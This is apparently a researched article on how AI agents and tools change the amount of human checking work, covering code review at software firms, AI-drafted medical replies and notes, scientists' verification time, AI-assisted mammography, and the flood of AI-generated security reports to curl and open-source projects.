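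The order of events at that company fits this explanation. Its queue for close review first grew much longer, as queues did at the other firms. The overall delay shrank only when fewer pull requests went through close review. Other firms might follow the same path as their agents produce more. But this is only one company, and some of the 655 firms could already have stopped reading, which an average would not show.

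The mandate is harder to assess. A target that counts merged pull requests gives everyone a reason to approve them, including reviewers, who need the same colleagues to approve their own work. He and colleagues looked for signs that people were gaming the target and found few. Output barely changed when the email went out, and developers did not split their work into smaller pieces. But these checks covered how developers submitted code, not how they reviewed it. All the reviewers received the same email on the same day, so there was no comparison group to show how they would have behaved without it.

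Automatic approval can explain only part of the decline in human review. It accounts for some of the pull requests that no person reviewed, but the share of human-reviewed pull requests with a written comment also fell, from about 44% (39 of 89) to 31% (21 of 68). If the company had only taken easy changes away from its reviewers, the remaining changes would probably have received comments more often.

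Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms in the November revision had adopted automated review tools, but that people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. The effect on human reviewers seems to depend on whether a firm lets the tool's review replace a person's, and practice varies widely. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisation relied on agents to review the code those same agents had written, and only 14% said it had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

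The two studies also use different measures, and the company with the mandate looks stricter when measured by comments per pull request. For a given developer, the average number of human comments per pull request (plus one, so that He and colleagues could take logarithms) was about 40% higher after the mandate, close to the 38.6% rise in comments per change in Chen and Stratton's revision. This average can rise even when fewer pull requests get any comment. For example, if reviewers go from leaving three comments on each of four pull requests out of ten to leaving nine on each of two, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.8 while the number of pull requests with comments halves. Some of the comments may also be pull request authors' replies to automated reviewers.

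Time to approval has a similar limitation, because it can be measured only for pull requests that someone approves. If a firm lets its simplest changes skip review, the remaining changes will be harder on average and take longer to approve. Review will then look slower and more thorough, even though people are checking a smaller share of the work. A better test would be the share of pull requests at each of the 655 firms that receive a substantive human review.

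The studies also differ in what they compare. The review shares at the single company are before-and-after figures, while Chen and Stratton subtract the change at firms that had not adopted agents, which removes any general trend toward lighter review. Suppose reviewers now write 30% fewer comments at firms without agents and 10% fewer at firms with them. A difference-in-differences estimate would show that agents made review stricter, even though a before-and-after comparison would show that review became lighter at the firms with agents.

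There is some evidence of such a trend. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) tracked 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after agents arrived, along with 228 developers in projects where agents were not active. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the change to wider shifts in how people develop software. But developers who worked with agents wrote pull request descriptions that were 76.8% longer and tested their code somewhat more, which could make a reviewer's job easier.

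Awan's comparison has a weakness that Demirer and colleagues took care to avoid. Developers in projects without visible agents may still have used AI tools on their own, or grown used to skimming AI-written code elsewhere, so AI could have caused part of the wider trend. The trend in these projects also may not hold inside companies, where managers can assign reviewers.

The samples differ as well. Woodruff suspects firms that pay for a service like Jellyfish are more disciplined than most. The company with the mandate had many new programs, and its gain from AI was concentrated in them. Adopting the tools raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. At a firm that mostly maintains old software, volume might never triple, and reviewers might manage to keep reading the code.

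### Two simulated futures for review

In the November revision, Chen and Stratton simulate the next five years, and Woodruff also reports the results. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off, because the code that agents add is worth less and less without more review. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to 2.8 times the level in the slow case. Both projections depend on a model fitted to data that end in August 2026, and on agents continuing to improve.

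The simulation covers output, not reviewers' hours. If each piece of software took as much review labour as it does now, 4.4 times as much finished software would need 4.4 times the review labour. Firms would have to cut review labour per piece by about 77% to keep the total constant. Any smaller cut would leave people with more reviewing than today, even in the future where review is fast.

The gap between the two futures also gives managers a strong reason to speed up review, and Woodruff worries about how they will do it. They could ask for smaller changes, write better tests and give reviewers tools that make changes easier to understand. They could also raise the limit below which changes need no human approval, or set a target for the time to merge. Both approaches reduce the time to approval, so a manager who watches only that number cannot tell them apart. At the company that He and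 colleagues studied, people were reading fewer of the merged pull requests, but the number merged did not show this.

Firms could instead reduce the number of changes that reach reviewers. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive, and that this filter has disappeared. CodeRabbit sells automated review, so Gill has an interest in describing review as the only filter left. Woodruff's first recommendation is to restore some restraint at the start by generating half as much code, limiting the size of each change, and having authors read what their agents wrote before they ask a colleague to. Having authors read the code first moves some of the checking from the reviewer to the author, but the time they spend on it is still oversight.

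## What do studies of other jobs show?

Outside software development, checking rarely leaves a dated record. Researchers have relied on interviews, surveys, payroll data and hospital system access logs, and few have timed the checking itself. Most of the studies also cover chatbots, or tools that draft one text or score one image, rather than agents. The most direct measurements come from medicine, where one tool made doctors read more and another cut their readings by nearly half.

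### Longer days at one firm, unchanged hours in Denmark

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of Berkeley's business school, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025 and published initial findings in the *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. Ye told Counts, who writes for the school, that she had regularly watched people work on site, attended meetings and carried out more than 40 interviews, in which employees explained what they now did differently.

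Ye describes three changes. People took on tasks that used to belong to someone else or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so their working day had fewer pauses. They also did more at once, such as reviewing code while an AI tool ran in the background, and some ran several agents at the same time. Often nobody had asked them to work this way. Employees described a sense of momentum while prompting, but when they looked back over a longer period, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off.

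*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Willison, 2026) quotes Ranganathan and Ye, who list "frequent checking of AI outputs" alongside constant switching of attention and a growing number of open tasks. They don't say how many hours the checking took, so their evidence concerns workload in general, at a firm where agents were only one of the tools.

They also had no comparison group, so employees may have attributed to AI extra work that had another cause, such as a new product or a departing colleague. Months of observation are better at showing how a rebound happens. In this case, people started tasks because starting had become easy. Ye thinks the extra effort can then become expected, as weekly rug cleaning did once families had vacuum cleaners. She presents this as a risk, and eight months is a short time to see it.

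Official records from Denmark show no increase in hours among workers who use chatbots. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed most useful, including teaching, accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to administrative data on pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Two years after the launch, users' recorded hours had not changed relative to non-users', and the data rule out an average effect of more than 2%, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week. The result was the same for people who used a chatbot every day.

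The Danish and Californian findings could both be right. Payroll records probably don't capture a prompt sent from home at nine in the evening. The Danish data also end in December 2024 and cover chatbots, whereas some of the people Ye watched in 2025 were giving work to agents.

A randomised trial comes closer to settling the question for simple assistants, because it measured work outside normal hours. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into the programs that office workers already used for email, documents and meetings. The six-month trial randomly assigned access to the tool among 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Four-fifths of the workers given access used it, and in the second half of the trial these users spent two fewer hours a week on email and did less work outside regular hours. The researchers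 detected no change in the number or mix of their tasks, so the trial showed no sign of the widening jobs that Ranganathan and Ye describe.

Two hours a week is a large saving on email, and it probably already allows for checking, since correcting a drafted email still counts as time spent on email. But the trial did not measure checking separately. It also took place in the tool's first year on the market, and several of the researchers work for Microsoft. Workers received the tool as individuals while their coworkers carried on as before, and Dillon and colleagues found that these workers mainly changed habits they could change alone. The trial therefore cannot show whether a whole firm with agents would reorganise who does what, or whether users' coworkers had more to read.

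### Small savings and new checking tasks

People can work the same hours but spend them differently. In an earlier version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated that chatbots saved an average of 3% of work time, or a little over an hour a week. In the 2026 version, 85% of users said they used the saved time for other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

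Some of those other tasks were new. Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% of users had taken on tasks that had not existed before, compared with about 17% where the employer encouraged chatbots, supplied them or trained workers to use them. Humlum and Vestergaard sorted workers' descriptions of these tasks and found that, of the new work related to AI, 42% involved producing content, 26% involved fitting the tools into the workplace, and 35% involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

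That 35% is a share of a small number, though it has attracted attention as evidence that AI turns workers into supervisors. If each of these workers had one new task, and all of the tasks were related to AI, about 6% of users at the more active workplaces had taken on a checking task (0.17 × 0.35 ≈ 0.06). The survey did not ask how long the tasks took. An hour of checking a week would have cancelled the average time saving, though the people doing it may have saved more than average.

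The Danish figures also combine two kinds of oversight. Some workers review drafts they asked a chatbot to write, while many teachers said their new task was detecting homework that pupils had written with AI. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot themselves, 10% reported new work because of AI.

One early study found less supervision. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customers asked for a manager less often when software suggested replies to customer-support workers during chats. Humlum and Vestergaard cite the study as evidence that such tools help the least experienced workers most. That would explain the drop in requests for a manager, since novices presumably have the most conversations that go wrong.

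These managers were overseeing people, not AI. The support workers had to judge each suggestion before they used it, and the drop in requests for a manager doesn't measure how much effort that took. The tool also only assisted the workers. When an AI agent answers the customer by itself, every request for a person becomes an escalation from the agent, and the number of escalations could easily rise.

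### Drafted replies to patients

American patients often send their doctors questions through their electronic health records. In 2023 the hospital group UC San Diego Health began offering its doctors AI-drafted replies to messages about prescriptions, test results, paperwork and general matters. A draft usually appeared within a minute of the patient's message. The doctor could edit it or write a reply from scratch, and had to send the reply themselves.

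*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) used the software's log of each click to time the reading of messages separately from the writing of replies. The study randomly assigned 25 volunteers to get AI drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later, and used 70 colleagues without the drafts as a further comparison. Across 10,679 replies, the time from opening a message to starting a reply, which includes any time the doctor spent on the draft, rose by 21.8%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, a change small enough to be due to chance, and replies became 17.9% longer.

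The effects amount to only a few seconds per message. The volunteers had typically spent about 26 seconds reading a message and 70 seconds answering it, so they spent about 6 seconds more on reading and perhaps 4 seconds less on writing. The hospital had hoped to cut the total time by 20%. Instead, the replies got longer for about the same effort, and some doctors thought they were kinder too.

One published example shows why the drafts saved so little. A patient wrote that their knee had recovered but their elbow hurt. The draft suggested an X-ray or physical therapy for the elbow, advice it was not supposed to give. The doctor kept the sentence about the knee and wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury and that the patient should come in for an examination. The doctor had to work out the right answer to see that the draft was wrong, and typing that answer then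 took only a moment.

Results from other hospitals varied. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork. In a five-week pilot, clinicians used AI drafts for 20% of their replies and said they felt less burdened and less exhausted, but logs showed no reduction in the time they spent reading or writing. In a longer pilot, staff used 38% of the drafts and answered 13 seconds faster on average. Support staff saved 23 seconds per message, while clinicians saved 3. This may be because support staff handle simpler questions or check the drafts less closely.

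*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* covers 75 health professionals in New York. Their software drafted a reply to every patient message, although 80% of messages were never answered. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. They finished with messages 6.76% sooner, but TechTarget quotes the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message.

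If a message takes 20 seconds to read, its draft takes another 27. If only one message in five gets a reply, someone who read every draft would spend 135 seconds on drafts for each reply sent, almost twice as long as the San Diego doctors took to write a reply. Staff no doubt ignored many of the drafts, but the researchers could not tell from the logs how many they read. Drafting replies only to messages likely to be answered would remove most of this burden, even if the drafts got no better.

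These trials used the language models of 2023 and 2024. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies published up to 2025 and found the same pattern of low use, near-universal editing and inconsistent time savings. *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, July 2026) reports that a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors concluded that drafts often create more editing work than they save. The researchers compared drafts with what doctors would write and did not time anyone at work. Their own adapted model reduced the editing by 26%, according to Patient Care Online (2026).

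### Why medical notes save more time than messages

Doctors have saved more time on the notes they write after seeing patients. Some hospitals use AI "scribes", which listen to the appointment and draft the note. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combined 17 studies that counted time spent reviewing and editing as well as drafting, and found a clear overall reduction. The results varied widely, and some small studies with disappointing results seem to have gone unpublished, so the true average saving is probably smaller. In one large randomised trial that Wang and Wang describe, AI wrote 38% of the notes, and doctors spent about 22 fewer minutes on notes for every eight hours with patients.

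The length of the original task probably explains much of the contrast. Replying to a patient took about 70 seconds, not much longer than reading a draft carefully, so there was little time to save. Therapists in another study took 23 minutes to write a discharge summary by hand and 10 minutes with AI. A doctor who has just seen the patient can also check a note from memory, whereas judging a suggested X-ray requires a new medical decision.

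The saving still depends on somebody reading the note. Wang and Wang describe a pilot in which reviewers examined 356 AI notes and found invented content in 11.5% and, in 5.3%, an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. Doctors changed a median of only 9% of the text, but like a silent approval in code review, that doesn't show how carefully they read it. Of 11 discharge summaries that researchers checked for safety, nine contained at least one error that needed a therapist's attention. The saving was real if therapists missed fewer errors in ten minutes than they would have made in 23, but nobody measured that.

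### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists seem to save much more time than Danish office workers, and they spend much more of it on checking. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), this average covers only those who reported a net saving, so the average for all scientists must be lower. The researchers also recruited through online panels, and Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that these may have attracted frequent users of AI.

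Unlike the Danish survey, this one asked about time spent on checking. Hall quotes Codreanu's figure that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the output, including 46% who spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters. These scientists work faster overall, but they now have to check output regularly. The figures are based on memory rather than logs, and people are bad at estimating how long they spend on small interruptions.

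In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed logs of more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise something, and they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. This suggests that they direct their attention to the harder cases. But when a scientist sent no follow-up, the logs don't show whether they read the answer carefully and found nothing wrong or copied it without reading it.

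Google and OpenAI both sell the tools they studied. The seven hours therefore call for more caution than the time spent on checking, which is unlikely to help sell them. The tools in both studies were mainly chatbots and, in Google's case, also coding assistants and specialised models that predict things such as the shape of a protein. Neither study isolates the effect of agents.

In the same survey, 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Some 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

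Whether this queue is oversight depends on the field and on where the hypothesis came from. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu explains that mathematicians and computer scientists check AI output by reading a proof or some code, while life scientists may have to test it in a laboratory. Gamble notes that in physical fields the check and the experiment are the same thing. A month of laboratory work to test whether a protein does a certain job is a very slow check on an AI model if the model predicted it, but ordinary research if a biologist thought of it during an afternoon that AI had freed, and the 41% includes both kinds of work.

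A longer list of ideas may also do no harm. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a year will probably learn more if it chooses them from 100 good ideas than from 20, as long as choosing doesn't take too long. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. Experiments have not kept pace with ideas, but the backlog isn't evidence that anyone is working longer hours, because it would keep growing even if the laboratories were fully staffed and no scientist worked overtime.

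### Half as much reading in breast screening

In Sweden's national screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) so that the second can catch what the first misses. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which scans needed a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual procedure or screening with AI.

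AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading fell by 44%. The size of the saving follows from the new rule, under which two radiologists read each scan that the AI scores a 10 and one radiologist reads each of the others. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women. If about 10 of their scans score a 10, the new rule takes 90 + 20 = 110 readings, which is 45% fewer. The saving can never exceed 50% as long as a radiologist looks at every scan. A count of readings also doesn't measure whether each one takes longer when the AI has marked the scan.

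To check whether the radiologists would miss more cancers with AI, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (roughly 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (roughly 93).

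The 12% cut reported in AusDoc's headline could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it did so by a small margin.

Gommers and colleagues also found that screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed by the end of the follow-up, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detections did not come from calling back more healthy women. These percentages imply that the radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. But the number of interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the additional 1.4 cancers per 1,000 would therefore not have appeared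 within the two years, and some might never have caused illness. The trial is good evidence that halving the reading did little or no harm, but weaker evidence that it made screening better.

MASAI measured checking directly, although the AI was a scoring tool and nothing like an agent. The AI removed the work of one radiologist checking another. Nobody had to review the AI's score as a separate task, because the remaining radiologist was reading the scan anyway.

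### Why the savings in screening lasted

The difference between breast screening and the other cases may be due to volume. The screening programme decides which women to invite, so reading each scan faster does not create extra scans that would use up the time saved. A scientist who gets ideas faster has no such limit on extra work.

But patients also decide how many messages they send, and the drafts still failed to save doctors much time. The number of messages was fixed, while the number of drafts went from none to one for every message. The conditions for checking differed in other ways as well:

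| Work | What people check | How they find out whether it is right | What sets the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | A draft and the message it answers | The doctor's own judgement | Patients send the messages; software drafts as many replies as its owner allows |
| Medical notes | A draft of the record | The doctor's memory of the appointment | The number of appointments |
| Research | Text, code and predictions | A proof, a program's test or an experiment | For ideas, almost nothing; for experiments, the laboratory |
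| Breast screening | The scan itself | Cancers diagnosed in the next two years | The number of women invited |

In screening, the AI's score allowed the hospital to drop a step. The draft replies gave doctors an extra text to read, and they still had to read the patient's message, form an opinion and take responsibility for the answer. If the Swedish researchers had kept both radiologists and also asked them to look at the AI's score, the workload would have gone up, however good the score was. A fixed volume of work can therefore preserve a saving, but only after people stop doing some part of the job.

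Dropping the second reading was acceptable because a wrong decision would eventually show up as a cancer. Fewer than two women in 1,000 had an interval cancer, so the trial needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up. Hospitals have no similar count of slightly misleading replies, and a laboratory may learn that a prediction was wrong only by doing the experiment it hoped to avoid. A company that wants to check fewer of its agents' tasks could run the same kind of trial if serious faults come to light and it gives the agents enough similar tasks to count those faults.

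The saving is also safe only within the screening programme. A health service could use it to invite younger women or to screen more often, but that would take a public decision and would not follow automatically from easier reading. The radiologists work in hospitals where other kinds of scan have multiplied for decades. AJMC quotes Gommers's hope that AI will free them for other clinical tasks and so perhaps shorten patients' waiting times. If it does, they will read fewer mammograms but do more of their other work, and their working week may be as long as before.

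## Who has to check agent output they did not ask for?

Code reviewers and doctors usually work for the organisation that chose the AI tool. If checking takes too long, a manager can move people from writing to reviewing, as firms in Chen and Stratton's data did. Volunteers who maintain free software and scientists who referee papers get much of the work they check from outsiders, who may never find out how long the checking took.

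Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it an externality. Suppose someone spends 15 minutes having an agent write a report, and a stranger spends three hours checking it. If the sender gains the equivalent of one hour, the sender comes out 45 minutes ahead, but the two people together lose two and a quarter hours. A time study that covered only senders would show a saving, just as a study that covered only housewives missed the hours that servants no longer worked.

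### Occasional and core contributors

Anyone can propose changes to open-source software, but a small core of experienced contributors usually reviews them and decides which to merge. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to both groups after GitHub released a preview of Copilot, then an autocomplete tool rather than an agent, in June 2021. The preview officially supported five programming languages, so they compared Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with projects in seven others, over the year before and the year after the release.

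Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests. For a given number of pull requests, authors also had to add 2.4% more follow-up changes after submitting. Xu and colleagues then divided 1,699 contributors into quarters by how many commits they had made before the preview:

| Contributors | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +44% | +18% | +1% |
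| Second quarter | +12% | +8% | +1% |
| Third quarter | −4% | +4% | −1% |
| Most active quarter (core) | −19% | +7% | +6.5% |

The evidence that the core contributors reviewed more is weaker than the evidence that they made fewer commits. The data are compatible with anything from 1% fewer reviews to 14% more. There is firmer evidence that the number of projects in which they reviewed rose, by about 5%.

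Reviewing also can't explain most of the lost code. Core contributors had averaged 976 commits and 166 reviews a year, so each made about 185 fewer commits and did 11 more reviews. Each additional review would have had to displace 17 commits to account for the whole drop. Part of the pattern may be regression to the mean, in which unusually active people tend to be less active the next year and the least active tend to become more active. The analysis does not appear to subtract the same drift among equally active people in the other languages. The records also don't identify who used Copilot, which was available mainly to Microsoft and GitHub employees and selected maintainers.

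The study therefore suggests that work moved from occasional contributors to core contributors, but it is only weak evidence of how much moved. It also predates agents, which can write a whole pull request for someone who doesn't understand it.

### What happened to curl's bug bounty

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, built into phones, cars and games consoles. Stenberg, in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. He founded the project and still leads it. From April 2019 until the end of January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real security flaws. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or roughly $1,150 each.

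For years, more than 15% of the reports submitted to a bug bounty described real flaws. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people submitted AI-written reports of flaws that often didn't exist. The bounty encouraged this. At $1,150 per confirmed flaw, a report with a 15% chance of being right earned about $172 on average, and one with a 5% chance earned about $57. If the first took ten hours of research and the second took 15 minutes with a chatbot, the careful researcher earned about $17 an hour and the careless one about $230. If maintainers spent three hours checking each report, the fall from 15% to 5% raised their time per real flaw from 20 hours to 60.

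curl tried to make people do their own research first. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people admitted it before everyone stopped. Banned users could return with a new account the next day, and public shaming worked only to some degree. Ending the bounty removed the payment, and at first the number of reports dropped sharply.

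The number of reports then rose again, even though curl offered no reward. By May 2026 curl was getting more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025. The reports were also much better. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, puts the share confirmed at 15% to 16%. When asked on social media what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". With twice as many reports and three times the share confirmed, curl had about six times as many real flaws to deal with.

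Better reports take more work to assess. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says each takes hours to days, although the repair is usually quick. Maintainers can dismiss a report about an invented function once they have looked for the function, but when a report correctly describes odd behaviour, they have the harder task of working out whether an attacker could use it. They also can't throw the reports away unread. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that leaving a real flaw in place because AI found it would only make users less safe.

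Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 24 October 2026 that about ten new reports had arrived each day for a while that month. At three hours each, checking them would take 30 hours a day, nearly four full-time people's work. Stenberg was already used to 50-hour weeks, and in the spring he had written that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

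### Flaws reported faster than projects repair them

AI companies also look for flaws themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model to search important software, and Anthropic reports some of the flaws it finds to open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at a security company. On 2 November the ledger had 5,276 flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed. Maintainers had received another 4,866 and had not yet been sent the remaining 193.

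By that count, projects had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its dashboard, where 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%, had a patch. *Glasswing* (2026), an article from the German AI news site KIberblick, explains the difference. The 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which a project has released a patch, whether or not the project replied to Anthropic.

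Even on the higher figure, the backlog grew. By 22 May, projects had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (Coopersmith 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The patched share doubled from 6% to 12% by November, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and projects patched about three.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity's own account, emphasises that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while 4,613 more findings became public. This is probably less bad than it sounds, because maintainers had had less than two months to deal with many of those findings and Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and advertises its products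 in the post.

At first, Anthropic took on part of the checking by having people review each finding before it told a project, which limited how many findings it could send. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says its models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The new service, described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, sends reports straight from the model to projects that agree to do the reviewing themselves.

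curl signed up and on 5 November received 45 reported vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts. Five were vulnerabilities, all minor, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Some reports included a usable patch, but more often a person had to work through a very long text and write the repair. Nearly two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still waiting.

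Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings that outside firms have reviewed are genuine. curl's rate is similar if "genuine" means that something was wrong with the code, which was true of 41 of 45 reports (91%). But only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standard, which it had recently raised, and the maintainers had to spend time finding out which ones. They had agreed to this, and Stenberg says they may leave if the findings remain so trivial, but they can't choose whether strangers send them reports.

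### A conference with twice as many papers

A curl maintainer can often check a bug report by running a demonstration of the bug, but scientists who referee papers rarely have such a decisive test. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) sorts ten common criteria by whether reviewers can establish the right answer at the time of review. It rates only the completeness of a paper's reporting as relatively easy to establish. Reviewers may miss deep technical errors, and whether a result is new or important may remain unclear for years. A polished but empty paper can therefore take as long to judge as a good one.

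STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded with experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about double the 800 that the committee gives for the two previous editions. If each paper needs three reviews, reviewers would have to write about 5,000.

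Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The cap stops one person from submitting dozens of papers, but it does not limit the total, since 333 people submitting five each would reach 1,665. Submissions doubled despite the new rules, though they might have risen more without them, and some of the additional papers may be good.

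### Poor work from colleagues

Office workers can impose the same burden on each other. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Harvard Business Review, 2025), by researchers from Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp, uses the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, and 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Respondents estimated that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with.

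The researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. With 41% of employees affected, a company with 10,000 staff would lose 10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12, or about $9 million a year. These figures rely on recipients' memories and their guesses about whether a colleague had used AI, and people more easily remember work that wasted their time than work that caused no trouble. Colleagues also sent each other careless work before AI, so the company would probably have lost part of the $9 million anyway. The estimate leaves out any time the senders saved. BetterUp sells its services to employers who worry about how their staff work together, which gives it a reason to highlight the problem.

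Still, the survey covers the work that falls on recipients, which most workplace studies miss. Dillon and colleagues' trial of Microsoft's office assistant, for example, did not cover the reading that the tool may have created for users' coworkers. Unlike curl's maintainers, the recipient in an office knows the sender and can hand the memo back, although a junior employee may hesitate to do that to a manager.

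### Making the sender pay

Some of the responses to unwanted AI output return part of the cost to the sender, and others only spread it or put it off:

| Response | Effect on the sender | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ending rewards | Less to gain from a careless report | Skilled researchers who relied on the money |
| Fee for each report | Pays before anyone reads it | People who cannot pay, or who report a flaw as a favour |
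| Cap on submissions | Has to choose what to send | Good work from prolific contributors |
| Video or other explanation | Has to learn and present the work | Able authors who present badly or lack time |
| Checking before sending | Bears most of the cost | Real flaws that nobody had time to confirm |
| Public handling of reports | None | Secrecy while a flaw is still open |
| Closed door | Has to wait | Time in which an attacker may find the same flaw |

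A fee would have made sense while curl paid a bounty. At $60 a report, someone with a 5% chance of being right would have lost $3 on average, while someone with a 15% chance would have gained $112. Without a bounty, a fee charges people for helping curl. Stenberg rejected the idea in January, partly because handling payments from many countries, refunds and disputes would create more work.

In October curl instead limited each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI. Contributors at the limit have to finish one before opening another, so poor work delays their next submission. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their agents produce. A STOC-style video tests their understanding more directly than curl's form, which asked reporters whether they had used AI and was easy to fill in falsely. But an author can read out an explanation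 that AI wrote, and a reviewer has to spend time checking whether the author understands it.

KIberblick runs a small flaw-finding service that checks every finding and adds a demonstration of the problem before it contacts a project. It says it has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have repaired 80% of them. That averages eight per project, close to Anthropic's 7.5, so the number of reports per project does not explain why Anthropic's repair rate is much lower. But KIberblick is describing its own service, and it may have chosen responsive projects or given them more time to make repairs. It acknowledges that checking limits how many flaws it can report.

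Temporarily refusing security reports saved curl's maintainers the most work in the short run. The project refused all of them from 1 July to 3 August 2026, except from customers who pay for support, according to The Stack's *curl takes security reports summer holiday*. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls the closure possibly the project's best decision in a long while and says it went fine. A month without an incident is weak evidence that longer closures would be safe, because attackers can run the same AI tools as researchers. The closure also did not stop the surge in October.

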